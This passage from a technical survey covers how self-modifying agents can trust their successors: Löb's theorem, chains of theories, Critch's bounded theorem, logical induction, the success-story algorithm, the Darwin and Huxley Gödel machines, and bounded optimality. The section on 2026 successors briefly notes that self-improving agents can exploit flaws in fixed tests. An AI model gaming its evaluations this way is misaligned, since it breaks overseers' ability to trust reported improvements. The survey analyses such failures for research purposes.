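Löb's theorem does not stop a theory from proving that a weaker one is sound, meaning that everything the weaker one proves is true. Let S₀ be standard set theory. Let S₁ be S₀ with added axioms stating that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same for S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, because step 3 of the argument is now one of its axioms. Three rewrites use up the chain:

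| Agent | Theory | What it can assume about its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | S₃ | Whatever S₂ proves is true |
| After one rewrite | S₂ | Whatever S₁ proves is true |
| After two rewrites | S₁ | Whatever S₀ proves is true |
| After three rewrites | S₀ | Nothing of this kind |

The original agent doesn't have to examine the later rewrites. If its successor proves in S₂ that the next rewrite is good, the original agent's axioms imply that it is. The last agent can still act on its own proofs and install a program that does not reason by proof, but it cannot use this argument to approve another proof searcher.

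Fallenstein and Soares, whose own example starts at level seven, do not find this solution particularly satisfactory. But the number of levels need not be a problem for an agent with a known lifetime. If each rewrite takes at least an hour, an agent that runs for 100 years can make at most 876,600 of them. It can start at level 876,600 and store its current level in 20 bits, since one rule defines all the theories.

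A designer could also tie the level to the clock, so that an agent with *R* cycles left uses the theory S with index *R*. This covers continuing as well as switching, because the agent's own later proofs also use weaker theories. The agent no longer has to allow for the possibility that its future searcher will prove falsehoods, but it still has to estimate what that searcher will find. However, a proof must be valid at the level the agent will have reached when it finishes the proof, so a long search cannot use the strongest axioms available at its start.

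A finite *T* therefore makes the chain long enough, but the chain has other drawbacks. The first theory makes the most assumptions, and the designer has to believe all of them. (Fallenstein and Soares note that every level can be proved consistent with one further assumption, that there exists a very large infinite set called a strongly inaccessible cardinal.) Later agents can prove less than earlier ones. As the previous section explained, losing an axiom can also make other proofs enormously longer, so a late agent may be unable to finish a proof that would have been easy for the first. Two agents also cannot use the chain to approve each other's rewrites, because each would need a stronger theory than the other's.

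If *T* is unknown and has no upper limit, no starting level is certain to be high enough.

### Putting off a task for ever

An agent that trusts its successors too much can fail in a different way. Suppose its only goal is to press a button, at any time. In each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its program unchanged. If it trusts its own future proofs, it can reason that in the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. Either way it presses the button eventually, so waiting is as good as pressing now. But the same argument works in every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

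Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. If the agent and its successor both use standard set theory, the agent cannot trust its future proofs, so this argument gives it no proof in favour of waiting, and it presses the button by default. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects the agent in this case, but they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

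A known last step removes the paradox. If the agent's life ends after step 3, waiting in step 3 is worth 0 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the agent may wait in steps 1 and 2 but presses the button in step 3. A descending chain of theories has the same effect. An agent that starts with S₃ can justify waiting at most three times, because it cannot justify another delay once it reaches S₀.

Even with the deadline, an agent cannot safely assume that its own theory is sound. By Löb's theorem, a theory that includes this assumption would be inconsistent, so the agent could "prove" that waiting in step 3 is fine.

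If the agent does not know *T* but has a 1 per cent chance of dying before each new step, waiting is worth at most 0.99. Pressing the button now is worth 1, so an agent that calculates correctly would prefer to press it.

A chain of full trust goes wrong if it has no last step. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an infinite series contains standard arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, the theories have only nonstandard models. These models satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Such a theory could prove that the agent presses the button in step *n* for some *n*, even though *n* is none of the steps 1, 2, 3 and so on.

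Trust can continue indefinitely if it is more limited. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every time *t*, a certain checkable condition holds". For example, the condition could be that the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*. "The agent will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no finite check can refute it. For discounted rewards, Fallenstein and Soares restate the target theorem in the permitted form, so an agent could justify any number of rewrites without knowing *T*.

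### Proofs of limited length

A real agent can complete proofs only up to some length, but Critch proved that a version of Löb's theorem still applies under this limit. His version replaces "*p* has a proof" with "*p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters", where *k* is a parameter the designer can set, such as the size of the agent's memory. Suppose a theory proves, for all *k* at once, that if *p*(*k*) has such a proof, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then the theory proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

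The theorem requires the limit *f*(*k*) to grow fast enough. Writing *k* takes about log₂ *k* binary digits, so applying a general theorem to one particular *k* takes a proof of at least that length. The limit must also leave room for a second proof in Löb's argument, which shows that the first one exists. If *E*(*n*) is the length needed to show within the theory that a proof of *n* characters exists, then *f*(*k*) must outgrow *E*(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*.

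Critch expects *E*(*n*) to be roughly proportional to *n* in a well-designed system, in which case *f*(*k*) only has to outgrow log *k*. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this linear estimate with a proved polynomial bound and shows that the theorem still holds. For *k* = 10¹², log₂ *k* is about 40. Even if *E*(*n*) were *n*³, *E*(log₂ *k*) would be about 64,000 characters before constant factors, while a limit of *f*(*k*) = *k* allows a trillion. An agent with enough room for useful proofs therefore usually has a limit that grows fast enough for the theorem to apply.

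Critch illustrates the result with a game between two copies of a program called FairBot. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects. Both copies cooperate if *k* is large enough, although they might seem bound to search up to the limit and then defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all gave the wrong answer at first.

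FairBot and its copy both cooperate if *k* is large enough. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes *p*(*k*) true. The theory can prove this implication for every *k*, so by Critch's theorem it proves *p*(*k*) for every large *k*. The conclusion is harmless here because the programs make it true. For an agent whose *p*(*k*) is "this dangerous rewrite is at least as good as the fallback", the same reasoning would prove a falsehood.

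Nobody knows how large *k* has to be in practice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem, namely how long the proof of *p* can be if the proof of "if *p* has a proof, then *p*" has *k* symbols. An explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Until someone finds one, a designer cannot use Critch's theorem to determine whether a machine with, say, 125 gigabytes of memory is above the threshold.

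Critch's theorem also does not rule out an agent that needs to trust proofs only up to one fixed length. For any fixed *n*, a consistent theory can prove that if a given statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols, then the statement is true. Pudlák's method from the previous section can also handle target theorems of limited complexity, because it shows that the sufficiently simple statements in such a proof are true.

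But to trust a successor's proofs, the agent needs a proof whose length is proportional to theirs. If its proof has to be ten times as long, an agent that can store only 10¹² symbols can approve a successor limited to proofs of 10¹¹ symbols. That successor can approve one limited to 10¹⁰, and after three rewrites the limit is 10⁹, even though the theory stays the same.

Two other papers also rely on limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that must verify each modification before adopting it. It argues that self-reference causes a failure that can be removed only in a restricted setting with bounded evaluation and finitely many proposed changes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon *T*. This guarantee is weaker than a target theorem because the successor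 may still be slightly worse.

### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, so some researchers have tried to base an agent's trust in itself on probabilities instead. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes one method, a program called a logical inductor that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own reasoning, and revises them as it computes.

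Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain the method as a market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the program's current probability for the statement. Suppose the program keeps pricing a certain kind of statement at 30 cents when 90 per cent of such statements are true. A trader who buys these shares gains an average of 60 cents per share. The program is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and takes limited risks can make unlimited profits. A logical inductor therefore has to correct such errors eventually.

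Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning strongly. However, the logical induction criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so a trader may still make a very large finite profit before the prices improve. An agent that runs for *T* steps may therefore stop while its probabilities are still poor. Using probabilities also doesn't automatically prevent the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues has the paradox in almost the same form.

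*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives preliminary results for agents that maximise expected utility. It uses updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its current observation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, a self-modifying policy is never strictly better than one that behaves identically without modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything at the start and never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

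Another version chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example by Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, forgetting its first choice before it makes the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes with 80 per cent probability that its other choice is red, then red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it chooses red. Demski and colleagues prove that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, but their proof assumes that such failures do not occur. They object that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

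Both results also ignore how much computation an agent uses. In this model, an agent's policy specifies which action follows each observation, but not how many steps the agent takes to compute that action. The theorems therefore do not cover a rewrite that produces the same actions in fewer steps, although saving steps is one of the main reasons a Gödel machine would rewrite itself.

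## Testing rewrites when no proof arrives in time

An agent that cannot prove that a rewrite is useful could install it and measure the result. But if the agent has only one life, a complete test would leave no time to use what it learned.

Schmidhuber argues for proof because, when the outcome of a long test is predictable, a Gödel machine can prove the outcome instead of running the test, and checking a proof takes few cycles. In the earlier example with random input bits, a few lines of proof replace a test that would use up every remaining cycle.

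The argument rules out complete tests, but an agent can still run partial ones. With 1,000 cycles left and ten behaviours to compare, it could try each for ten cycles and use the best for the remaining 900. This works only if ten cycles are enough to show the difference. The petrol robot earns 1 an hour whether it drives towards the depot or stays where it is, so a one-hour test cannot distinguish a plan with an expected life of 13.7 hours from one that ends after five. An agent that relies on partial tests has to assume something about how early rewards relate to later ones.

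### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997), published six years before the first Gödel machine paper, describes a method for an agent that lives once, from time 0 to *T*. Before each rewrite, the agent uses a stack to save the parts of its program that it is about to change, and it records the time and its total reward so far. From time to time it calls the success-story algorithm, which undoes rewrites that were not followed by a rise in reward per unit of time.

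Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to the present time *t*, and let *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ be the recorded times that are still on the stack, oldest first. After each call, the following holds:

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂))/(*t* − *t*₂) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₙ))/(*t* − *t*ₙ)

The first term is the agent's average reward over its whole life, and each later term is its average reward since a more recent rewrite. Suppose an agent has made three rewrites and called the algorithm just before each one. It calls the algorithm again in cycle 1,000, when its total reward is 230.

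| Start of the period | Cycle | Total reward by then | Reward per cycle from then to cycle 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 0 | 0 | 230/1,000 = 0.23 |
| Rewrite A | 200 | 20 | 210/800 = 0.26 |
| Rewrite B | 500 | 80 | 150/500 = 0.30 |
| Rewrite C | 800 | 200 | 30/200 = 0.15 |

The algorithm starts at the top of the stack. The average since C is lower than the average since B, so it restores the program that C replaced. The average since B is higher than the average since A, so the algorithm keeps B and stops. It doesn't have to check A, because earlier calls already put the lower entries in order and the newest successful period cannot reverse that order. The remaining chain is 0.23 < 0.26 < 0.30.

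The agent treats learning as an action like any other. If it spends 50 cycles analysing its past, those cycles count in the denominator of every reward average, so a rewrite that makes the agent think too long tends to lower its own average and be removed. Rewrites can also change how the agent makes later rewrites. Each rewrite gets credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward from later improvements it made possible.

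Schmidhuber and colleagues used the success-story algorithm to supervise a version of Levin's search that raises the probabilities of a program's instructions when the program solves a problem. With 16 instructions and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of each successful instruction rises from 0.0625 to 0.156, which makes a successful ten-instruction program about 9,500 times as probable. But every competing instruction loses a tenth of its probability, which can slow the search for a different kind of solution. The algorithm undoes such changes if the agent's reward per unit of time does not rise. Schmidhuber and colleagues report large savings in search time on sequences of increasingly complex environments.

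### What the success-story algorithm cannot guarantee

The chain of inequalities describes only past rewards. Until the next call, the agent assumes that the surviving rewrites will remain useful, although it has only one observation of each, the average reward since that rewrite was made. If the environment starts giving more reward for unrelated reasons, a useless rewrite can survive.

The algorithm can also undo a useful rewrite because of a later mistake. Suppose the agent earns nothing after installing C and does not call the algorithm until cycle 1,400, when its total reward is still 200. The average reward per cycle since C is 0, the average since B is 120/900 = 0.13, and the average since A is 180/1,200 = 0.15. The algorithm undoes C and then B, even though the agent earned 0.4 per cycle between installing B and installing C.

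Calling the algorithm too early causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 a day, then adopts a rewrite that makes it practise for ten days without reward and receive 2 a day afterwards. Its average since the rewrite passes 1 only after day 20, so an earlier call discards the rewrite. Schmidhuber and colleagues know of no generally good rule for timing the calls and let the agent's own program learn when to make them.

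They also state that the method cannot guarantee that reward will keep rising or that the total will be the highest possible, and that nothing reasonable can be said in general about how fast it improves. An agent can satisfy the chain trivially by never changing itself. Undoing a rewrite restores the old program but not the lost time, and a robot wrecked by driving off a cliff can no longer call the algorithm.

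A designer can use this method together with proof. Schmidhuber suggests that such learners could serve as a Gödel machine's initial solver, so the agent could improve by trial and error while its proof searcher runs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, drop the requirement of proof and test each rewrite on programming tasks. Their agent is a Python program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It can change its own code, including its tools and how it uses the model, but not the model itself.

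The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of the agents it creates. Each of its 80 iterations has four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes the tests, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

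An agent with score α and *n* working children has a weight of 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(α − 0.5))) divided by 1 + *n*. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine such children has a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves a fifth of them and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it. The lineage of the best agent includes two rewrites that lowered the score. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

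The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40 per cent of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages.

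Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second-last row suggests that agents become better at improving agents. The last row shows how much the archive matters. About half of the new agents could no longer edit code properly, and without an archive the system has to build on the latest working rewrite, with whatever abilities it has left.

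The best SWE-bench agent also improved when it ran on another language model, from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Polyglot agent gained only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points with two other models.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so $22,000 would pay for only about 63 such tests, even if the modifications were free.

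### How much a short test can show

A proof from true axioms never approves a harmful rewrite, but a test can. *The Self-Improvement Problem* calls an approval method sound if it approves only strict improvements and complete if it approves all of them. It proves that, for sufficiently expressive agents, no program that always gives an answer is both sound and complete. A Gödel machine is incomplete because it ignores improvements that it cannot prove. A benchmark test is incomplete and also unsound, since an agent can score well by luck.

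If an agent's true success rate is 50 per cent, its score on 60 independent tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points. If a rewrite raised the true rate to 53 per cent, each version would have to attempt about 2,200 tasks for the gain to equal two standard errors of the difference between their scores. At the SWE-bench prices above, that would cost about $13,000 per version, and testing both would cost more than the whole run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number needed, but small gains remain expensive to detect.

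Luck matters more when the best of many agents is chosen. If 40 agents all had a true rate of 50 per cent, the highest score among them on 60 tasks would be about 64 per cent on average. In the Polyglot results, the best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the subset used during the search but 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, while the first agent's score hardly changed. Choosing the highest score would be expected to produce a drop like this, but part of it may also come from rewrites that suit the tasks in the subset.

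### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that agents better at programming tasks are also better at modifying themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, question this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify next based on the combined results of each agent and its descendants, called the agent's clade. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 9 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 24 of 40. A has the better score of its own, but its clade has solved 15 of 50 tasks, or 30 per cent, while B's has solved 28 of 50, or 56 per cent. The machine is therefore much more likely to modify B. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number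 for each agent from the success rates that are plausible given the results so far, and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results can still be picked, but this becomes less likely as the budget runs out.

The system also decides after every task whether to test again or create a new agent. After *N* test runs, it creates a new agent if there are no more than *N*^0.6 agents, which allows about 55 agents for 800 runs. A new agent that fails its first tasks therefore isn't automatically tested on another 50.

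Wang and colleagues compared three systems that started from the same agent, with 800 test runs each. One was Robeyns and colleagues' Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies its best version so far.

| | Score on 60 SWE-bench tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
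| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The experiments cost about $5,000 in total, partly because Wang and colleagues used cheaper language models. The saving in computing time is large, but the Darwin and Huxley machines' SWE-bench scores differ by only two tasks out of 60.

In a larger experiment with 8,000 test runs on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the resulting agent "human-level", meaning it matches the best human-designed agents. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it scored 40.1 per cent and a leading human-designed agent with the same language model scored 39.6. The difference is one task, so the result supports their claim of a match but does not show that the new agent is better.

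### Successors in 2026

The Darwin and Huxley machines use a fixed test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that agents can exhaust such a test or learn to exploit its flaws, and lets the evaluators evolve with the agents. A new evaluator replaces an old one only if it passes a check against known correct results that don't depend on any evaluator. Schmidhuber's design is stricter, since a Gödel machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old function.

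*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another 2026 system, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. How much a system gains from improving the agent that makes the modifications seems to vary. When the first agent made all modifications, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench. In *SelfSearch* (2026), which searches without rewards, the same restriction lowered the average score by only 1.7 points with one language model and 2.9 with another.

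*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Changzhi Liu and colleagues, uses what it calls comparative evolution. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a system by Liu and colleagues, most likely this one, scored 78.3 per cent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. The system used a newer language model than the Darwin and Huxley machines did, so comparing final scores cannot separate the effect of the search from that of the model.

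### What plays the part of lifetime and memory

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine's changeable state consists of its agents' code and its archive, while calls to the language model and feedback from tests are outside resources. Wang and colleagues likewise treat the language model as fixed hardware. This gives a rough correspondence with Schmidhuber's machine:

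| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | *T* cycles | 80 modifications | 800 or 8,000 test runs |
| Memory that a rewrite can change | All the software | One agent's code | One agent's code |
| Record of earlier work | Anywhere in the state | Archive with scores | Tree of agents with test results |
| What no rewrite can change | Hardware | Language model, tests, choice of parents | Language model, tests, choice of parents |

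The systems also limit the time for each task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives an agent one hour per run, or five in the larger experiment, much as AIXI(t,l) allows each program *t* steps per action.

Working memory is also limited, because a language model can read only a certain amount of text at once. SICA, which gives each agent access to the whole history of earlier modifications, ran into this limit in the SWE-bench comparison. After 360 of its 800 test runs, its requests were repeatedly too long for the model.

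### How closely they approximate a Gödel machine

Zhang and colleagues call their system an attempt to realise the dream of a Gödel machine, and don't claim that its rewrites are optimal. Wang and colleagues make a more precise claim. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. They prove that a system with access to the exact value could do what a Gödel machine would do, under these assumptions:

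- Only the final agent's score counts, and no reward arrives earlier.
- Every test can start afresh, and its expected result does not depend on when it happens or on earlier events.
- The axioms are complete and describe the utility function fully.
- Proofs take no time, each modification takes one unit of a known budget, and nothing else takes any.

In this setting, the Gödel machine compares one parent with one child at a time and chooses which to modify next. The best choice is the agent with the higher expected final score. The machine can never return to a discarded agent, so the final agent must come from the chosen agent's clade. The expected final score therefore equals the chosen agent's clade-metaproductivity, and a system that could look up this value for both agents would always choose correctly.

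The theorem is sound, but it assumes that proofs use none of the machine's budget, which removes the problem that makes a Gödel machine hard to build. Such a machine never has to choose between searching for a proof and collecting reward, and with complete axioms it never misses an improvement for lack of a proof. The actual Huxley-Gödel Machine has a different budget, which includes test runs that the theorem leaves out.

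It also only estimates the clade's value, using the average result of existing descendants rather than the best future one. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, this estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best score among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. Those figures give more weight to agents with more test results, and the unweighted correlations are 0.51 and 0.41. Wang and colleagues don't prove how much a given error in the estimate lowers the final score, so "approximation" in their title describes the design, not a guaranteed level of performance.

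They acknowledge that, unlike Schmidhuber's original analysis, theirs does not cover a single life without repeatable trials. Each agent gets a fresh copy of the environment for each task, so a mistake in one test cannot harm it in the next. Only the search as a whole has something like a single life, because it cannot get back a test run it has used. Its only reward arrives at the end, as in Schmidhuber's path-finding example. But no agent can rewrite the program that allocates the test runs.

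The argument that testing uses up the agent's life is much weaker when the environment can be copied. Sixty one-hour tests, run one after another, take less than 0.01% of a 100-year life. However, they measure performance only on one-hour tasks, so a designer still has to assume that this predicts what the agent will do over decades. Copying is also not an option for the petrol robot, which cannot restart its world after driving off a cliff.

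*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, an agent that modifies its own tools during a programming task. Any time it spends on a new tool leaves less time for the task. Schmidhuber's utility function was designed to capture this trade-off.

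## Judging a program by the machine that runs it

The standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) is the best program a given machine could run. The paper calls a program bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected utility in the environments the designer has in mind. Tests and proofs compare one program with another, but they don't measure how far a program falls short of the best one its machine could run.

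### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian describe the machine as a fixed interpreter, *M*. In each time step it runs the program for a limited number of instructions, updates the program's internal state and produces an action, which may be to do nothing. Let *V*(*p*, *M*, *E*) be the expected utility of running program *p* on *M* in a set of environments *E*. Then *p* is bounded-optimal if

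*V*(*p*, *M*, *E*) ≥ *V*(*q*, *M*, *E*) for every program *q* that *M* can run.

Bounded optimality differs from three older standards. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which no real agent can do because working out the action takes time. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually works out what would have been best when it started. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Metalevel rationality requires the best sequence of computations for each decision, but finding that sequence also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by comparing whole programs. If a program spends a second choosing what to compute, its utility already reflects the delay.

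The machine determines which behaviours are feasible. A computer could find perfect chess moves by searching every line to the end of the game, but it would run out of time and lose. Russell and Subramanian consider a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits. This memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because the number is finite, at least one of these programs has the best expected score in tournaments, although nobody knows which.

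A limit on memory can also change which behaviour is best. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, two unlimited players will defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's 1985 theorem that two finite automata can settle into almost complete cooperation if each has fewer states than an exponential function of the number of rounds.

### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

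Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. When a signal indicates that the next letter is coming, the machine must act immediately to avoid a jam. Its program is a sequence of recognition rules, each with a running time and a quality, which is the chance that its answer is right. When the signal comes, the machine uses the answer from the highest-quality rule it has finished running.

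If the arrival time of the next letter is known in advance, the best program is a single rule, the most accurate one that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead subtracts a fixed amount from a rule's quality, the best program is the rule with the highest quality after the subtraction. When the arrival time is random, a sequence of rules can be better than a single rule, because a quick rule provides an answer in case a slower one does not finish.

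Suppose three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The second rule alone finishes in time with probability 0.5, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The third is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the first and then the second is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which only equals the best single rule. If the first rule had a quality of 0.3, the sequence would be worth 0.30 and would beat every single rule.

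In a simulation with 40 neural networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds to run, the machine did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the arrival times varied more.

The best sequence can always run its rules in order of quality, which leaves 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) sequences to compare. Russell and Subramanian's method avoids comparing them all by filling in a table of the best value for each last rule and finishing time. The method takes about 1.3 million steps here, a number proportional to the square of the number of rules times their total running time. If a designer has to learn the rules from examples, the program's value is still within 0.02 of the optimum when the rules are within 0.01 of the best possible quality and the quality estimates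 are accurate to 0.005.

These results depend on a simple setting in which programs are sequences of ready-made rules and a mistake with one letter does not affect the next. For an agent with a single life, a mistake can affect what happens later, and there are far more programs to choose from. The definition still applies to such an agent, but Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve in larger sets of programs.

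### Allowing for a faster machine

Asymptotic bounded optimality is a looser standard. A program meets it if there is a constant *k* such that, on a machine *k* times as fast, the program does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. This has to hold for the worst environment of every complexity above some threshold. The definition can use *k* times as much memory instead of *k* times the speed.

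Optimal order is a special case, in which utility depends only on how soon a correct answer arrives. The looser standard shares its weaknesses, since *k* may be enormous and an agent may meet only environments below the threshold. Russell and Subramanian's most useful result covers a case where the extra factor is small.

Many methods must be given a time limit in advance. When the deadline is unknown, one can run such a method with a limit of 1, then 2, then 4, and so on, and keep the result of the longest completed run.

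| Budget of the run | Time when it finishes | Longest completed run just before then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 |

The run with budget 2ⁱ finishes at time 1 + 2 + … + 2ⁱ = 2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1 and remains the longest completed run until the next one finishes, at 2ⁱ⁺² − 1. The worst time for a deadline is just before the next run finishes, when the elapsed time is almost (2ⁱ⁺² − 1)/2ⁱ = 4 − 1/2ⁱ times the longest completed budget. So at any time *t* after the first run, the method has completed a run with a budget of more than *t*/4, and a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

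Another growth rate would increase the overhead. According to *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021), budgets that grow by a factor *b* have an overhead factor of at most *b*²/(*b* − 1). Since (*b* − 2)² is never negative, *b*² is at least 4(*b* − 1), so this bound is lowest at *b* = 2, where it equals 4. Growth factors of 1.5 and 3 both give 4.5. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues state in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) that no schedule can guarantee a factor below 4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve 4 under mild assumptions. The phases of Schmidhuber's proof search also double in length and have the same overhead factor.

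A designer who expects the deadline after 100 years can multiply all the budgets by the same number so that a run with a 50-year budget finishes exactly then, which lowers the factor to 2. But if the deadline comes a day earlier, the longest completed run has a budget of 25 years and the factor is 4 again. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every schedule that achieves 2 for a correct prediction and never exceeds 4 is this sensitive to a small error in the prediction. With a probability distribution for the deadline instead of a single date, they can guarantee an average factor of about 2.8.

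Russell and Subramanian also apply doubling to the three recognition rules. For budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the best choices are no rule, the first rule, the first rule again and the third rule. If the next letter again arrives within 10 seconds, the values are:

| Program | Original machine | Machine four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Best sequence for that machine | 0.25 | 0.58 |

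Doubling run on the fast machine easily beats the best program on the original machine, as the theorem guarantees, but it achieves less than two thirds of what is possible when run on the original machine.

Doubling works only if each run can start afresh. It suits Schmidhuber's path-finding machine, which is rewarded only for the shortest path it has found by the end. The petrol robot cannot use it to test ways of driving, because it cannot return to its starting point with a full tank after each run. The program also needs a condition for stopping. A signal at the deadline is enough, but if every second of delay makes the answer worth less, the designer must specify how good an answer has to be for the program to stop.

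### From a separate machine to an embedded agent

Russell and Subramanian's machine is separate from the environment, so nothing in the environment can damage it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation in three stages.

The candidates are all policies that take at most *t* steps per interaction and fit into *l* bits, including working memory. In each interaction, the policy receives an observation and outputs an action and the policy to use next, which may be a rewritten version of itself. If it runs out of steps, default values replace its output. The best initial policy is the one with the highest expected utility over a universal distribution of environments, similar to AIXI's.

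AIXI(t,l) has the same two parameters but would exceed these limits, because *t* applies to each of its programs separately. With *l* = 20, it may take about a million times as many steps per action as Orseau and Ring allow. Their best policy is computable because it runs within fixed limits, but its definition is incomputable, so it gives no general method for finding the policy.

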